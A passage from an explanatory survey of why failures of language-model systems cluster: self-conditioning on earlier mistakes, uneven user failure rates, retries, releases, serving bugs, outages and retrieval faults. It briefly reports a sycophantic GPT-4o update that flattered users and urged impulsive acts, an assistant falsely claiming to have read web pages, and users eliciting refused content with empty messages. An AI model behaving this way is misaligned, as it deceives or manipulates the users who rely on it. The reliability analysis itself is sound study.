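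To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which shows the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as they added errors, and because length was the same in every condition, the errors must have caused the additional drop.

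Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so size had largely removed the effect of length over that range. Errors in the history still made these models worse. They did not affect versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that the reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers.

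Showing only the most recent turns also helped models without that training, because it left fewer old mistakes for them to read. This works for a running total, which needs only the latest value, but many tasks depend on information from much earlier. Asking the models to recheck their previous answers gave mixed results and used up the context faster.

This design gives strong causal evidence that mistakes in the history can lower accuracy, but the errors are artificial and the task is very simple. It does not show how much such mistakes contribute to failures in ordinary agent runs. Sinha and colleagues made a rough estimate by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resembled self-conditioning. These figures rest on one group's reading of failed runs, which the group did not compare with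 successful runs that may also contain repeated mistakes.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, process a ledger one record at a time. Each answer included a running count of the records and was added to the model's history. At about step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in one answer and changed nothing else. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by 10 after 16 to 20 more steps. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

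The number of errors in each run depends on the scoring. Sinha and colleagues mark a turn as correct if the model updates the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong, so each run would contain only the inserted error. Serval compares every count with the true one, so each run contains an unbroken string of errors. A team that counted wrong lines would see a long burst, even though the model made no new mistake. Carrying a wrong value forward is a different problem from becoming more prone to new mistakes, and a reminder of the correct value addresses only the first.

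Irrelevant text could cause counting errors even when no error was inserted. In 400-step runs without added text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on either of two machines. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before every message, the model miscounted in all 20 runs on both machines. In a 200-step follow-up, the same block caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when an exact reminder accompanied it. A single reminder just after the first counting error was much less reliable. Among 15 runs with an error, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, four recovered and later relapsed, one recovered briefly, five never recovered, and one ended too soon to judge.

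### Separating length from earlier errors

Serval also used the ledger to measure the hazard, which is the chance of an error at each step in a run with no earlier errors. Some record codes appeared twice, and the model had to flag the repeats. In this part of the task, the hazard rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. A second machine gave nearly the same result. Serval reports the hazard instead of the share of runs still free of errors because that share falls over time even if the hazard is constant.

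A rising hazard for one kind of error could still come from self-conditioning on other kinds, because a run may already contain a wrong sum or a miscopied code before its first missed repeat. Serval repeated the calculation, counting each run only up to and including its first error of any kind, so that every step counted had an error-free history. On the first machine, there were 3 errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it. On the second, there were 2 errors in 2,612 steps before step 200 and 5 in 414 steps after it.

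The hazard still rose more than tenfold, so self-conditioning cannot explain the rise in these runs. Stopping at the first error also selects for runs that were going well, which should lower the measured late hazard. But the late figures are based on five errors per machine, and Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data.

Later steps were harder partly because the task itself had become harder, so the rise need not be due to the length of the input. The design included repeats 150 or 300 steps apart, which can only occur late in a run. Repeats 5 or 40 steps apart occurred throughout, and the model missed them no more often after step 200 than before. The model also wrongly flagged new codes as repeats once in 3,860 opportunities before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. By then it had many more codes to confuse with one another.

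### What recorded runs can show

Reasoning models may ignore mistakes in earlier turns, but their earlier reasoning remains in the input while they write a single answer. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B, which made 100 attempts at each of 60 problems from a mathematics competition for school students. They had the same model, with reasoning off, score each line for how strongly it reconsidered or retracted earlier work. They counted successive backtracks no more than 500 words apart as one burst.

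On the 2024 problems, correct traces averaged 1.9 bursts of two or more backtracks, and wrong traces averaged 4.8. The difference was in the same direction in 11 other pairings of models and problem sets. Wrong traces were also much longer, with a median of 14,898 words against 5,752, so both kinds had roughly 0.3 bursts per thousand words.

Counting bursts can hide differences in density, because backtracks that come very close together merge into one burst. Comparing traces at equal relative progress gives better evidence. In the last twentieth of a trace, 4–5% of lines were backtracks in correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. Part of the gap is probably due to how traces end, since a model that has found a convincing answer stops revising and writes it out.

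The 500-word rule doesn't account for chance either. If backtracks occur at random, averaging one per 500 words, 63% of them will follow the previous one within 500 words. Shuffling the line scores within each trace would show how much clustering to expect by chance. A backtrack is also an attempt to fix something rather than an error itself, and the first substantial one usually came earlier in correct traces than in wrong ones.

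Early backtracking was a poor warning signal. Rezazadeh and Davoodi used it to discard 22% of the 2024 traces after 2,000 words, and 73.5% of the remaining traces were correct, compared with 73.2% with no filter. At 12,000 words their filter raised the figure to 79.4%, but discarding every trace longer than that gave 80.6%. They also pool traces from easy and hard problems when comparing correct and wrong ones, even though they have 100 attempts at each problem. Harder problems could therefore produce longer traces, more backtracks and more wrong answers without any backtrack causing another.

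Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, analysed 207,443 chatbot replies in 3,278 conversations. Stanford researchers had collected the conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm, and had labelled the replies for various kinds of behaviour. Whether a reply was undesirable had a correlation of 0.090 with whether the next one was. When Johnson and Huo shuffled the labels within each conversation, the correlation averaged −0.067 over 100 shuffles, none of which reached 0.090. The shuffled average is negative because each conversation keeps its number of undesirable replies, so placing one leaves fewer for the other positions.

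This rules out the possibility that some conversations merely have a higher constant rate of undesirable replies than others. It doesn't show that the chatbot's earlier replies caused the later ones, because the user's messages also matter. The odds of an undesirable reply were 2.7 times as high if the user's previous message was labeled undesirable. A user who returns to a dangerous topic for ten messages would produce a run of bad replies, and so would a chatbot that encouraged the user to keep going.

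Conversation length made almost no difference (odds ratio 1.04), which is evidence against growing context as the explanation here. The strongest predictor was the share of earlier content with an undesirable label (odds ratio 4.7). Johnson and Huo take this ordering as support for their theory of how conversations tip, in which the text so far pulls the model towards one type of answer. But a conversation with a high rate of undesirable content from the beginning would also build up a high share, so this ratio can't distinguish self-conditioning from rates that differ between conversations. The result also concerns harmful behaviour among 19 people who had all reported harm, and may not carry over to factual mistakes or ordinary users.

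Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, controls for difficulty by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 515 had both successes and failures. For each task, Lee defined the canonical path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families, then measured how closely each run's set of tools matched it. Successful runs matched it better than failed runs of the same model on the same task, by 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1.

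Departures from the path also came in clusters. A call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to use a tool outside the set if the previous call had done so, against a base rate of 18.1%. The estimate accounts for each run's own average, so it reflects more than some runs straying more often than others. Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift.

Repeated use of the same tool could explain some of this effect. An agent that opens an uncommon spreadsheet tool will probably call it several times in a row, and each call counts as a departure. Departures also aren't necessarily errors. The effect was almost as strong in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7 points).

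Lee also argues that failure is gradual, because successful and failed runs matched the path equally well, within the noise, until past the halfway point. The measure itself partly produces this pattern. Early in a run an agent has used only a few tools, so scores can't differ much. A failed run that stops before using the last tools on the list will score lower because it failed.

Holding the model and the task fixed removes the most obvious alternative explanations, but Lee acknowledges that something else about a run could cause both the departures and the failure. A slow or faulty tool, for instance, might push the agent towards substitutes and also spoil its result. He estimates that restarting, three-quarters of the way through, the third of runs that match the path least would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This calculated figure assumes that restarted runs would follow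 the path as closely as successful ones do.

To test the mechanism, he proposes branching each run at that point. One copy would continue unchanged, and the other would go back to an opening sequence of tools from the canonical path. This reset changes both the agent's transcript and its working files, so a developer could not tell from a higher success rate which one to repair. Separate branches could clean only the transcript or restore only the files. If cleaning the transcript alone rescued most runs, self-conditioning would be the main problem. If only restoring the files helped, the agent would have been reasoning well enough from a damaged starting point.

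## Users, repeated prompts and uneven failure rates

Failures can also come in runs even when no failure influences another. A user who spends an afternoon on one task sends many similar prompts and often rewords a request after a bad answer. If the assistant handles that kind of request badly, this user sees one failure after another, while a user with a different task may see none. In this section, a trial is one request, each user or prompt has a fixed failure rate p, and f is the average of these rates.

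### Fewer people see a failure, and they see more of them

Suppose 1% of an assistant's users have a failure rate of 10% and the other 99% never see a failure. If everyone sends equally many requests, the long-run failure rate is 0.1%. An operator who assumed every user had that rate would expect 1 − 0.999^20, or 1.98%, of them to see at least one failure in 20 requests. But only the affected users can see one, and 88% of them do, which is 0.88% of all users. The expected total number of failures is the same in both cases, so the users who see any failures see more of them on average.

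| Requests per user | Users who see a failure, if all have a 0.1% rate | Users who see a failure, if 1% have a 10% rate | Failures per user who sees any, equal rates | Failures per user who sees any, uneven rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.41% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.98% | 0.88% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 9.52% | 1.00% | 1.1 | 10.0 |

When a user makes two requests, the chance that both succeed is the average of (1 − p)² across users, which equals (1 − f)² plus the variance of p. A variance is never negative, so differences between users can only raise the chance of two successes. This is the two-step formula from the previous section, where the covariance between the user's two requests is the variance of p.

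For n requests, the graph of (1 − p)^n against p curves upward, so it never goes below a straight line that touches it. The line that touches it at p = f is (1 − f)^n − n(1 − f)^(n−1) × (p − f). Averaged over users, the last term is zero, because the differences between p and f cancel out. Therefore

average of (1 − p)^n ≥ (1 − f)^n

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal only if n is 1 or every user has the same rate.

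A user's history also helps predict whether their next request will fail. A user who has had one failure must be among the affected 1%, so their next request fails with probability 10%. After 20 successes, the chance that a user is affected drops from 1% to 0.12%, and the chance that their next request fails drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,200.

For the same reason, a test with few users can miss a problem however many requests they send. If 100 randomly chosen users send 100 requests each, the chance that none of the 10,000 requests fails is 37%, almost exactly the chance that none of the 100 users is affected. If 10,000 users send one request each, the chance of seeing no failures is about 1 in 22,000.

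### Why users have different rates

Zhao argues that reliability depends on how people use a system as well as on the system itself. He borrows the idea of an operational profile, the probability distribution of a user's requests, from software engineering. In the simplest case, where a program always gives the same response to the same input, a user's failure rate is the total probability of the inputs on which the program fails. Two people can have very different failure rates with the same program because one of them sends those inputs more often. They can also disagree about what counts as a failure, for example if only one of them needs a formal tone in an email.

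The article is an argument for a research programme and contains no new deployment data. It cites earlier results in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's requests resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, about 13% would fail. With the proportions reversed, about 41% would fail. The study behind these scores also assumed its mixes of tasks instead of measuring real ones.

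Zhao cites a finding that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. People probably keep their formatting habits, so two users who ask the same questions could have persistently different failure rates. Zhao points out that such results do not establish how often formatting causes failures in practice, because that depends on the formats people use.

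### How much users repeat themselves

Uneven failure rates produce visible runs of failures only if the same people keep coming back with similar requests. The best public evidence is WildChat, a collection of conversations between anonymous users and a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. It includes a hashed IP address for each conversation, which identifies people imperfectly because they share addresses and change them.

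Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used WildChat and another public collection to measure whether users stop writing after a model refuses a request. He grouped the conversations by model and pool and analysed each group separately. In the largest group, 36,410 conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, 92.9% came from an address with more than one conversation in the group. The share ranged from 34% to 96% across the ten WildChat groups. The largest group contains only conversations whose first message had at least a slight risk score from a moderation filter, so its users may return more often than ordinary ones. In the three groups drawn from general traffic, the shares were 44%, 59% and 83%.

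Kireyev estimated that a refusal by this GPT-4 Turbo model lowered the chance of another message from the user by 13.4 percentage points. If the conversations were independent, the 95% interval would run from 12.2 to 14.6 points. When he grouped them by address to account for repeat users, it ran from 7.1 to 19.7, about five times as wide. The design effect is therefore roughly 27, so the 36,410 conversations gave about as much precision as 1,300 independent ones.

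For GPT-3.5 Turbo, grouping conversations by address increased the standard error by a factor of 6.55. The interval for the rise in further messages after a refusal had been 6.0 to 10.3 points, and it widened to −5.9 to +22.2. Addresses in that group averaged only three conversations each, so the large increase suggests that a few very heavy users dominated the estimate. In a GPT-4o group where only 34% of conversations came from repeat addresses, the interval hardly changed. Of the 13 groups with enough data for a precise estimate, ten had a significant effect when conversations were treated as independent, and seven did after grouping by address. These design effects apply to users' decisions to keep writing, so they can't be used for a failure rate, which may depend more or less strongly on the user.

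Kireyev also had a model classify what users wrote next. After a refusal, 58% of non-empty messages retried or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal. After an answer, 83% repeated or refined the previous request. Consecutive requests in these conversations were therefore usually about the same thing, which is when uneven failure rates produce runs of failures.

Recurrence across conversations is more informative about the cause, because the WildChat assistant could not see its mistakes from earlier conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2026) examined 754 conversations about programming for requests that assumed an ability the assistant lacked. Users at 144 addresses expected it to open web pages. Users at 26 of these addresses (18%) did so in more than one conversation,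 and they accounted for 47% of all such conversations. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers had removed near-duplicate conversations, 18 of which involved web pages.

The 62 conversations requesting images or other non-text output all came from different addresses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people stop asking when a failure is obvious. The assistant explicitly declined in 63% of these conversations, but in only 25% of those about web pages, where it sometimes falsely claimed to have read the page. The researchers acknowledge that people who get an obvious failure may instead leave and never appear in the log again. Users may also repeat habits more often than exact prompts. In an earlier random sample of 500 programming conversations, the team saw few cases of users sending the same prompt again.

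### Prompts that pass five times and fail later

The inequality also applies to prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a set of mostly harmful requests, to two small models. They collected five answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another. An answer counted as a failure if another model judged it harmful or not a proper refusal.

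Qwen 2.5 7B failed on 7.50% of answers in the short run, which had five answers per prompt, and 7.54% in the long run, which had 150. The number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. If every prompt had failed at the average rate, about 1,840 prompts would have failed at least once in the short run, and all of them would have in the long run. But nearly three-quarters of the prompts never failed in the long run, and the rest failed about 41 times in 150 on average. Gemma 3n E4B failed on 0.63% of answers in both runs, and the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Equal rates would have produced about 3,500 in the long run.

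A few passes are weak evidence that a particular prompt rarely fails. Of the 4,923 prompts that passed all five samples with Qwen, 790 (16.0%) failed at least once in the long run. A prompt with a 2% failure rate has a 90% chance of passing five times and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150 samples. With no failures in five samples, the 95% upper bound on a prompt's failure rate is 45%.

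Judge errors could inflate the number of these late failures. The judge and a human reviewer agreed on 80% of 200 answers, and the reviewer found about a fifth of the answers the judge had flagged acceptable. If the judge wrongly flagged one good answer in 860 at random, 16% of safe prompts would seem to fail at least once in 150 samples. With the same judge, however, only 3.8% of the Gemma prompts that passed five samples failed later. If the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers, random false alarms account for at most about a quarter of Qwen's late failures.

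Broadwater and Broadwater also tried to predict which of the clean prompts would fail later. They trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of the prompts and the results of the first five samples. For Qwen, 40.8% of the clean prompts it ranked in the riskiest tenth failed in the long run, 2.54 times the rate for all clean prompts. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did almost as well, at 2.40 times. So similar prompts tend to have similar failure rates, much as failing inputs lay close together in Bishop's reactor programs. A user who rewords a failing request will therefore often send another one with a high failure rate.

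### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

How often a prompt fails determines whether it is worth sending again. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives a way to measure this. It takes at least 30 samples per question and divides a model's error into bias, which repeats in every sample, and variance, which changes between samples. It calls the share due to variance the incoherence of the errors.

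Their coding benchmark checks each solution with pass-or-fail unit tests. A test that fails with probability p contributes an error of p, of which p² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Over many tests, the incoherence is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the average p² to the average p. That ratio is the chance that a second independent attempt fails when the first one did, so for pass-or-fail outcomes, incoherence is the chance that retrying a failure succeeds. It is 90% in the example with 1% of users affected, and 66% in the earlier example with scanned forms, where a request that follows a failure by the same user fails 34% of the time.

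Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. Because harder questions take more reasoning, the researchers also split the samples for each question into halves by reasoning length. The longer half was much more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

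Retrying should therefore help more after a long attempt than after a short one, but long agent tasks are also the hardest to retry. An agent may already have sent an email or changed a database, and a new attempt would start from the altered state. Hägele and colleagues consider combining many attempts impractical when actions can't be undone.

For questions that only need an answer, combining attempts works as theory predicts. Researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the group size, while bias stayed the same. Majority voting has a similar limit, because it increases the error rate when the model is usually wrong. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of five answers is wrong 6% of the time, but if it gets the question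 wrong 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 68% of the time.

If software can detect a failure and retry, a request fails for good only when every attempt fails. Three attempts at a prompt with failure rate p all fail with probability p³, and by the same inequality the average of p³ is at least f³. In the example with scanned forms, the average failure rate is 5%, so three independent attempts at that rate would all fail about once in 8,000 requests. In fact all three fail once in 145 requests, and almost all of those failures come from users with scanned forms. Each failed retry is evidence that the prompt has a high failure rate, so after two or three failures it makes more sense to change the prompt, switch models or ask a person than to keep retrying.

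In Kireyev's logs, one request for a cartoon plot appeared word for word in ten conversations, and the model refused it nine times, compared with a refusal rate of 16% for the whole group. Resending that prompt would usually bring another refusal. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model generate another reply, which in a spot check often contained what the model had just refused to write.

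Incoherence may overstate how much resending an identical prompt helps. On the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples shown before each question, so part of the variance they measured comes from changing the input. Someone who resends the same text does not benefit from that part.

### Telling uneven rates from self-excitation

The within-user shuffle described earlier can distinguish uneven failure rates from self-excitation that fades as the user sends more requests, but it can't detect self-excitation that never fades.

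Suppose a user's next request fails with probability (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k of that user's n requests so far have failed. Every user then starts with a failure rate of 1/2, and each failure makes later ones more likely. The first two requests both fail with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. A failure followed by a success has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does a success followed by a failure.

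Now suppose failures have no effect on one another and each user has a fixed failure rate p, with rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of p² is 1/3 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6, so these sequences are exactly as likely as before. The two processes match for sequences of any length, which is a known property of the Pólya urn model, and similar pairs exist for lower failure rates. An analyst who has only the order of each user's successes and failures cannot tell which process produced them, however long the log is.

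If failures cluster because the model reads its own mistakes, the raised risk should disappear when the user starts a new conversation, but it should continue if the user's prompts are the cause. Memory carried between conversations weakens this test, so the log should record whether memory was on. People also tend to start a new conversation when they change tasks, which could lower the failure rate even if earlier failures don't make later ones more likely. The comparison is therefore much stronger when the same prompt appears both after a failure and at the start of a new conversation.

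Kireyev compared conversations that opened with nearly identical prompts, where the model had refused one and answered the other partly by chance. As a further test, an analyst could apply the same method to failures and compare how often the second request failed after an opening failure and after an opening success. If uneven rates are the only cause of clustering, the second request should fail equally often in both groups, because the opening prompts had the same failure rate. Self-excitation would make it fail more often after an opening failure. In Kireyev's three largest groups, 77–84% of the matched pairs came from a single address, which is useful here because it also holds the user fixed.

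Users' reactions complicate this comparison. After a failure they often resend the difficult request, while after a success they may move on to an easier one. Some also leave. Kireyev found that a refusal significantly reduced the chance of another message in seven of the 13 groups, by 3 to 17 percentage points, so the people who stay may be unusually persistent or have unusually hard requests. To avoid both problems, a developer can replay the logged conversations, sending the same second request many times after the failed opening and after the successful one, and compare the two failure rates.

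## Releases, serving faults and other bad periods

Failures caused by shared state, such as a new model version, a broken server or an out-of-date search index, affect many unconnected people at once, so they cluster in calendar time. A trial here is one request unless stated otherwise.

### New versions of a model or prompt

A release changes the system for everyone who receives it, and its effects usually end abruptly when the developer reverses it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored the new version over the weekend, changed its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) late on Sunday, and began restoring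 the previous version on Monday 28 April. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the bad period lasted roughly five days.

OpenAI's evaluations before the release had generally looked good. Users in an A/B test, where a small group tries the new version while everyone else keeps the old one, seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because a user who enjoys flattery may well give it a thumbs-up. A log that counted only thumbs-down ratings as failures might show no burst.

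In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect the company's API, which developers use to access the same models directly.

| Change | Period in 2026 | Whom it affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
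| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March–7 April | Users who kept the default | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April | Sessions resumed after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Instruction to write less | 16–20 April | Users of three models | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

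The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and none of the three was active between 10 and 16 April. Each affected different users, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. A failure rate pooled over all users would also have been hard to distinguish from normal variation. Grouping sessions by version, reasoning setting and whether they had been idle would have separated the three causes.

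The second change clustered failures by release and by session. Anthropic meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user resumed an idle session, to make resuming cheaper. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Everyone had the faulty version, but the bug affected only sessions with a long pause, and it affected them until they ended.

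An analyst could easily have mistaken this for self-excitation, because bad turns followed good ones and starting a new session removed the problem, as it would if the model had been reading its own mistakes. Comparing sessions from before and after 26 March would have helped distinguish the two, because self-excitation would have appeared in both periods.

The bug got past code review, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product, and the company needed more than a week to find it. Users had records of their own sessions, however, and InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match the ones she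 found.

### A fault in the serving system

A company runs a popular model on many servers, and load-balancing software helps decide which one handles each request. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three bugs in its serving system. The first sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for inputs of up to a million tokens.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing bug begins and affects about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
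| 25 August | A faulty server setting starts to put stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese ones, into some English answers |
| 26 August | New code for choosing tokens exposes a compiler bug that can drop the most probable token |
| 29 August | A routine load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
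| 2 September | Engineers reverse the faulty setting |
| 4 September | They deploy the routing fix and withdraw the token-choosing code for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | They withdraw that code for Opus 3 |
| 16–18 September | The routing fix reaches Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock |

The routing was "sticky", meaning that a server that had handled a request was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Suppose a user sends 20 requests in the worst hour. If the load balancer had chosen a server independently for each request, 97% of such users would have reached a wrong server at least once, and the average user would have had 3.2 misrouted requests. With perfectly sticky routing, 16% of users would have had all 20 requests misrouted and the other 84% none. The share of misrouted requests is 16% in both cases, but the design effect for estimating that share is 1 with independent routing and 20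 with perfectly sticky routing.

Actual routing fell between these extremes. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one misrouted message. Others had no trouble, and Anthropic describes the resulting reports as confusing and contradictory. The company's figures count misrouted requests, not wrong answers, so they do not give a failure rate.

The errors depended more on the serving path than on the model. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud, and the other two bugs affected neither platform. Sending the same prompts to one model on two platforms is therefore a useful test for a serving fault.

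Anthropic attributes its slow detection to noisy evaluations, Claude's frequent recovery from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules that limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. A fault that affects a small share of traffic is also very hard to detect in a pooled average. Suppose that requests fail 2% of the time on the right servers and 20% on the wrong ones. Misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate from 2% to 2.14%, and a team would need about 150,000 requests from before the bug and as many from after it began to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If 16% were misrouted, about 600 requests from each period would be enough. If the log identified the server, the team could compare the two kinds of server directly, with about 45 requests to each.

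### What outage records measure

Users notice an outage more easily than a worse answer because they get an error. Chu, Talluri and colleagues studied eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI (*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, 2025). Their dataset, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), comes from the providers' status pages up to August 2024. ChatGPT's failures were rarer than Claude's but took longer to resolve, and failures at both companies followed strong weekly and monthly cycles. Either weekday traffic or weekday releases could produce a weekly cycle.

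More recent data show a similar difference between the two companies. *AIDA* (2026), a registry covering January 2025 to October 2026, lists 303 outages totalling 838 hours for Anthropic's developer services and 175 totalling 887 hours for OpenAI's. The total outage time is almost the same, but OpenAI's outages were fewer and longer, averaging 5.1 hours compared with 2.8 for Anthropic's.

Outages can also look clustered by chance. *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article from October 2026, reports four incidents of elevated errors at Anthropic in under two days. At the registry's average of 0.45 outages a day, independent outages would produce four or more in about five of the 334 two-day periods the registry covers. The article also mentions overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026. If their outages were independent and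 lasted as long as the registry indicates, all three would be down together for about 40 minutes in 22 months, so a single overlap is weak evidence of a common cause. Both calculations are rough, because the registry and the article may not count the same kinds of incident.

Status pages also miss or misdate faults that produce worse answers instead of errors. Anthropic first published *Model output quality* (2025), its public notice of that year's bugs, on 9 September, 35 days after the routing bug began. The notice described two bugs, and the postmortem later described a third. A researcher who used the notice's publication date as the start of the bad period would have placed the start after the main fixes.

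Internal incident records cover some of the causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents at Microsoft and that mitigation times differed significantly from those of other cloud services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 severe incidents and attributed about 60% to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. One such incident can disrupt thousands of requests, so these figures are closer to counts of bursts than of failures. Estimating a failure rate from them would require knowing the size of each burst.

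### Bursts in older distributed systems

Researchers measured bursts of failures in networked computers long before companies ran language models on them. Gallet and colleagues cite a study of a VAXcluster, an early system of linked machines, in which 58% of errors came in bursts across several machines. In both the VAXcluster and Grid'5000, a French research network, about 30% of failures involved several machines. Gallet and colleagues also cite an estimate that engineers may overstate a system's availability tenfold when as few as 10% of failures are correlated.

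The most detailed precedent is *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, in which Ford, Labelle and colleagues (2010) recorded a year of storage node failures at Google. Storage nodes are the programs that manage the disks on each machine, and the data covered tens of clusters with 1,000 to 7,000 nodes each. The researchers put two successive failures in the same burst if the second began within 120 seconds of the first. That window is longer than the interval between the system's health checks, and widening it further hardly changed the share of failures in large bursts.

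Under this rule, 37% of failures belonged to a burst of at least two nodes. An unrelated failure would join a burst by chance 8% of the time. Ford and colleagues conclude that close to 37% of failures were truly correlated. Correcting for failures that joined a burst by chance lowers that to about 32%, since 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.08 is roughly 0.37.

The bursts followed two broad patterns. In some, many nodes failed in quick succession, for example after a power cut. In others, fewer nodes failed at evenly spaced intervals, as happens when operators restart or upgrade machines in turn. Large bursts tended to affect machines in the same rack.

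Google protected data by keeping several copies on different nodes, but bursts of failures made the extra copies much less useful. With three copies and independent failures, a model predicted that a given piece of data would become unavailable once every 1.35 billion days on average. Including correlated failures cut that to 6.8 million days, about 200 times less. Adding a fourth copy lengthened the average time about 2,000-fold under independence but only about 20-fold with correlation. In the correlated model, one event can disable several copies, but separate events are independent, which is similar to how bursts are modeled with the extremal index.

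Placing two copies in each of two data centres made the wait almost 80 times as long as keeping all four in one, because fewer events could affect every copy. Fallback models need the same separation. Tech Trenches points out that a product falling back from Opus to Sonnet to Haiku on one company's API can hit the same error three times. Agents that share a model also tend to fail together, even on different servers.

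### Tools and data sources

A product that combines a model with search, databases and other software can have a bad period while its model works normally. Of the 150 production incidents in *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), 25.3% began in retrieval, the step that finds documents for the model to read, and 19.3% began in tools. In eight of ten incidents that involved tool timeouts, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes. Requests waiting on the tool stayed open, using up memory and blocking other requests, so users who did not need the tool could also be affected.

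Index drift, which accounted for 10.7% of the incidents, is harder to notice. A search index stores each document as a list of numbers so that software can compare it with a question. If the documents change, or a new model produces the numbers for the questions but not for the documents, the matches get worse. In one example, the average similarity between questions and results fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search kept returning the usual number of documents. In the incidents studied, retrieval failures multiplied the model's own errors by 2.3. Classifying failures by symptom would have recorded many of these as model errors.

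Faults like these can last a long time. One personal-assistant agent had been running continuously since March 2026, with roughly 40 scheduled jobs and eight model providers. Over eight weeks, its operators documented 22 incidents, which went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests, but people looking at its output caught about 70% of the failures that had raised no usable alarm. A review of 15 incidents found that the checks would have prevented none of them, but they blocked 87% from recurring.

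If 22 incidents in 56 days lasted five days each on average, about two faults would be active at any moment. With that much overlap, there would be no quiet stretch for comparison, and the system would appear to have a steady, high failure rate. Sorting failures by cause could still show when each fault began and ended.

### What users ask, and when

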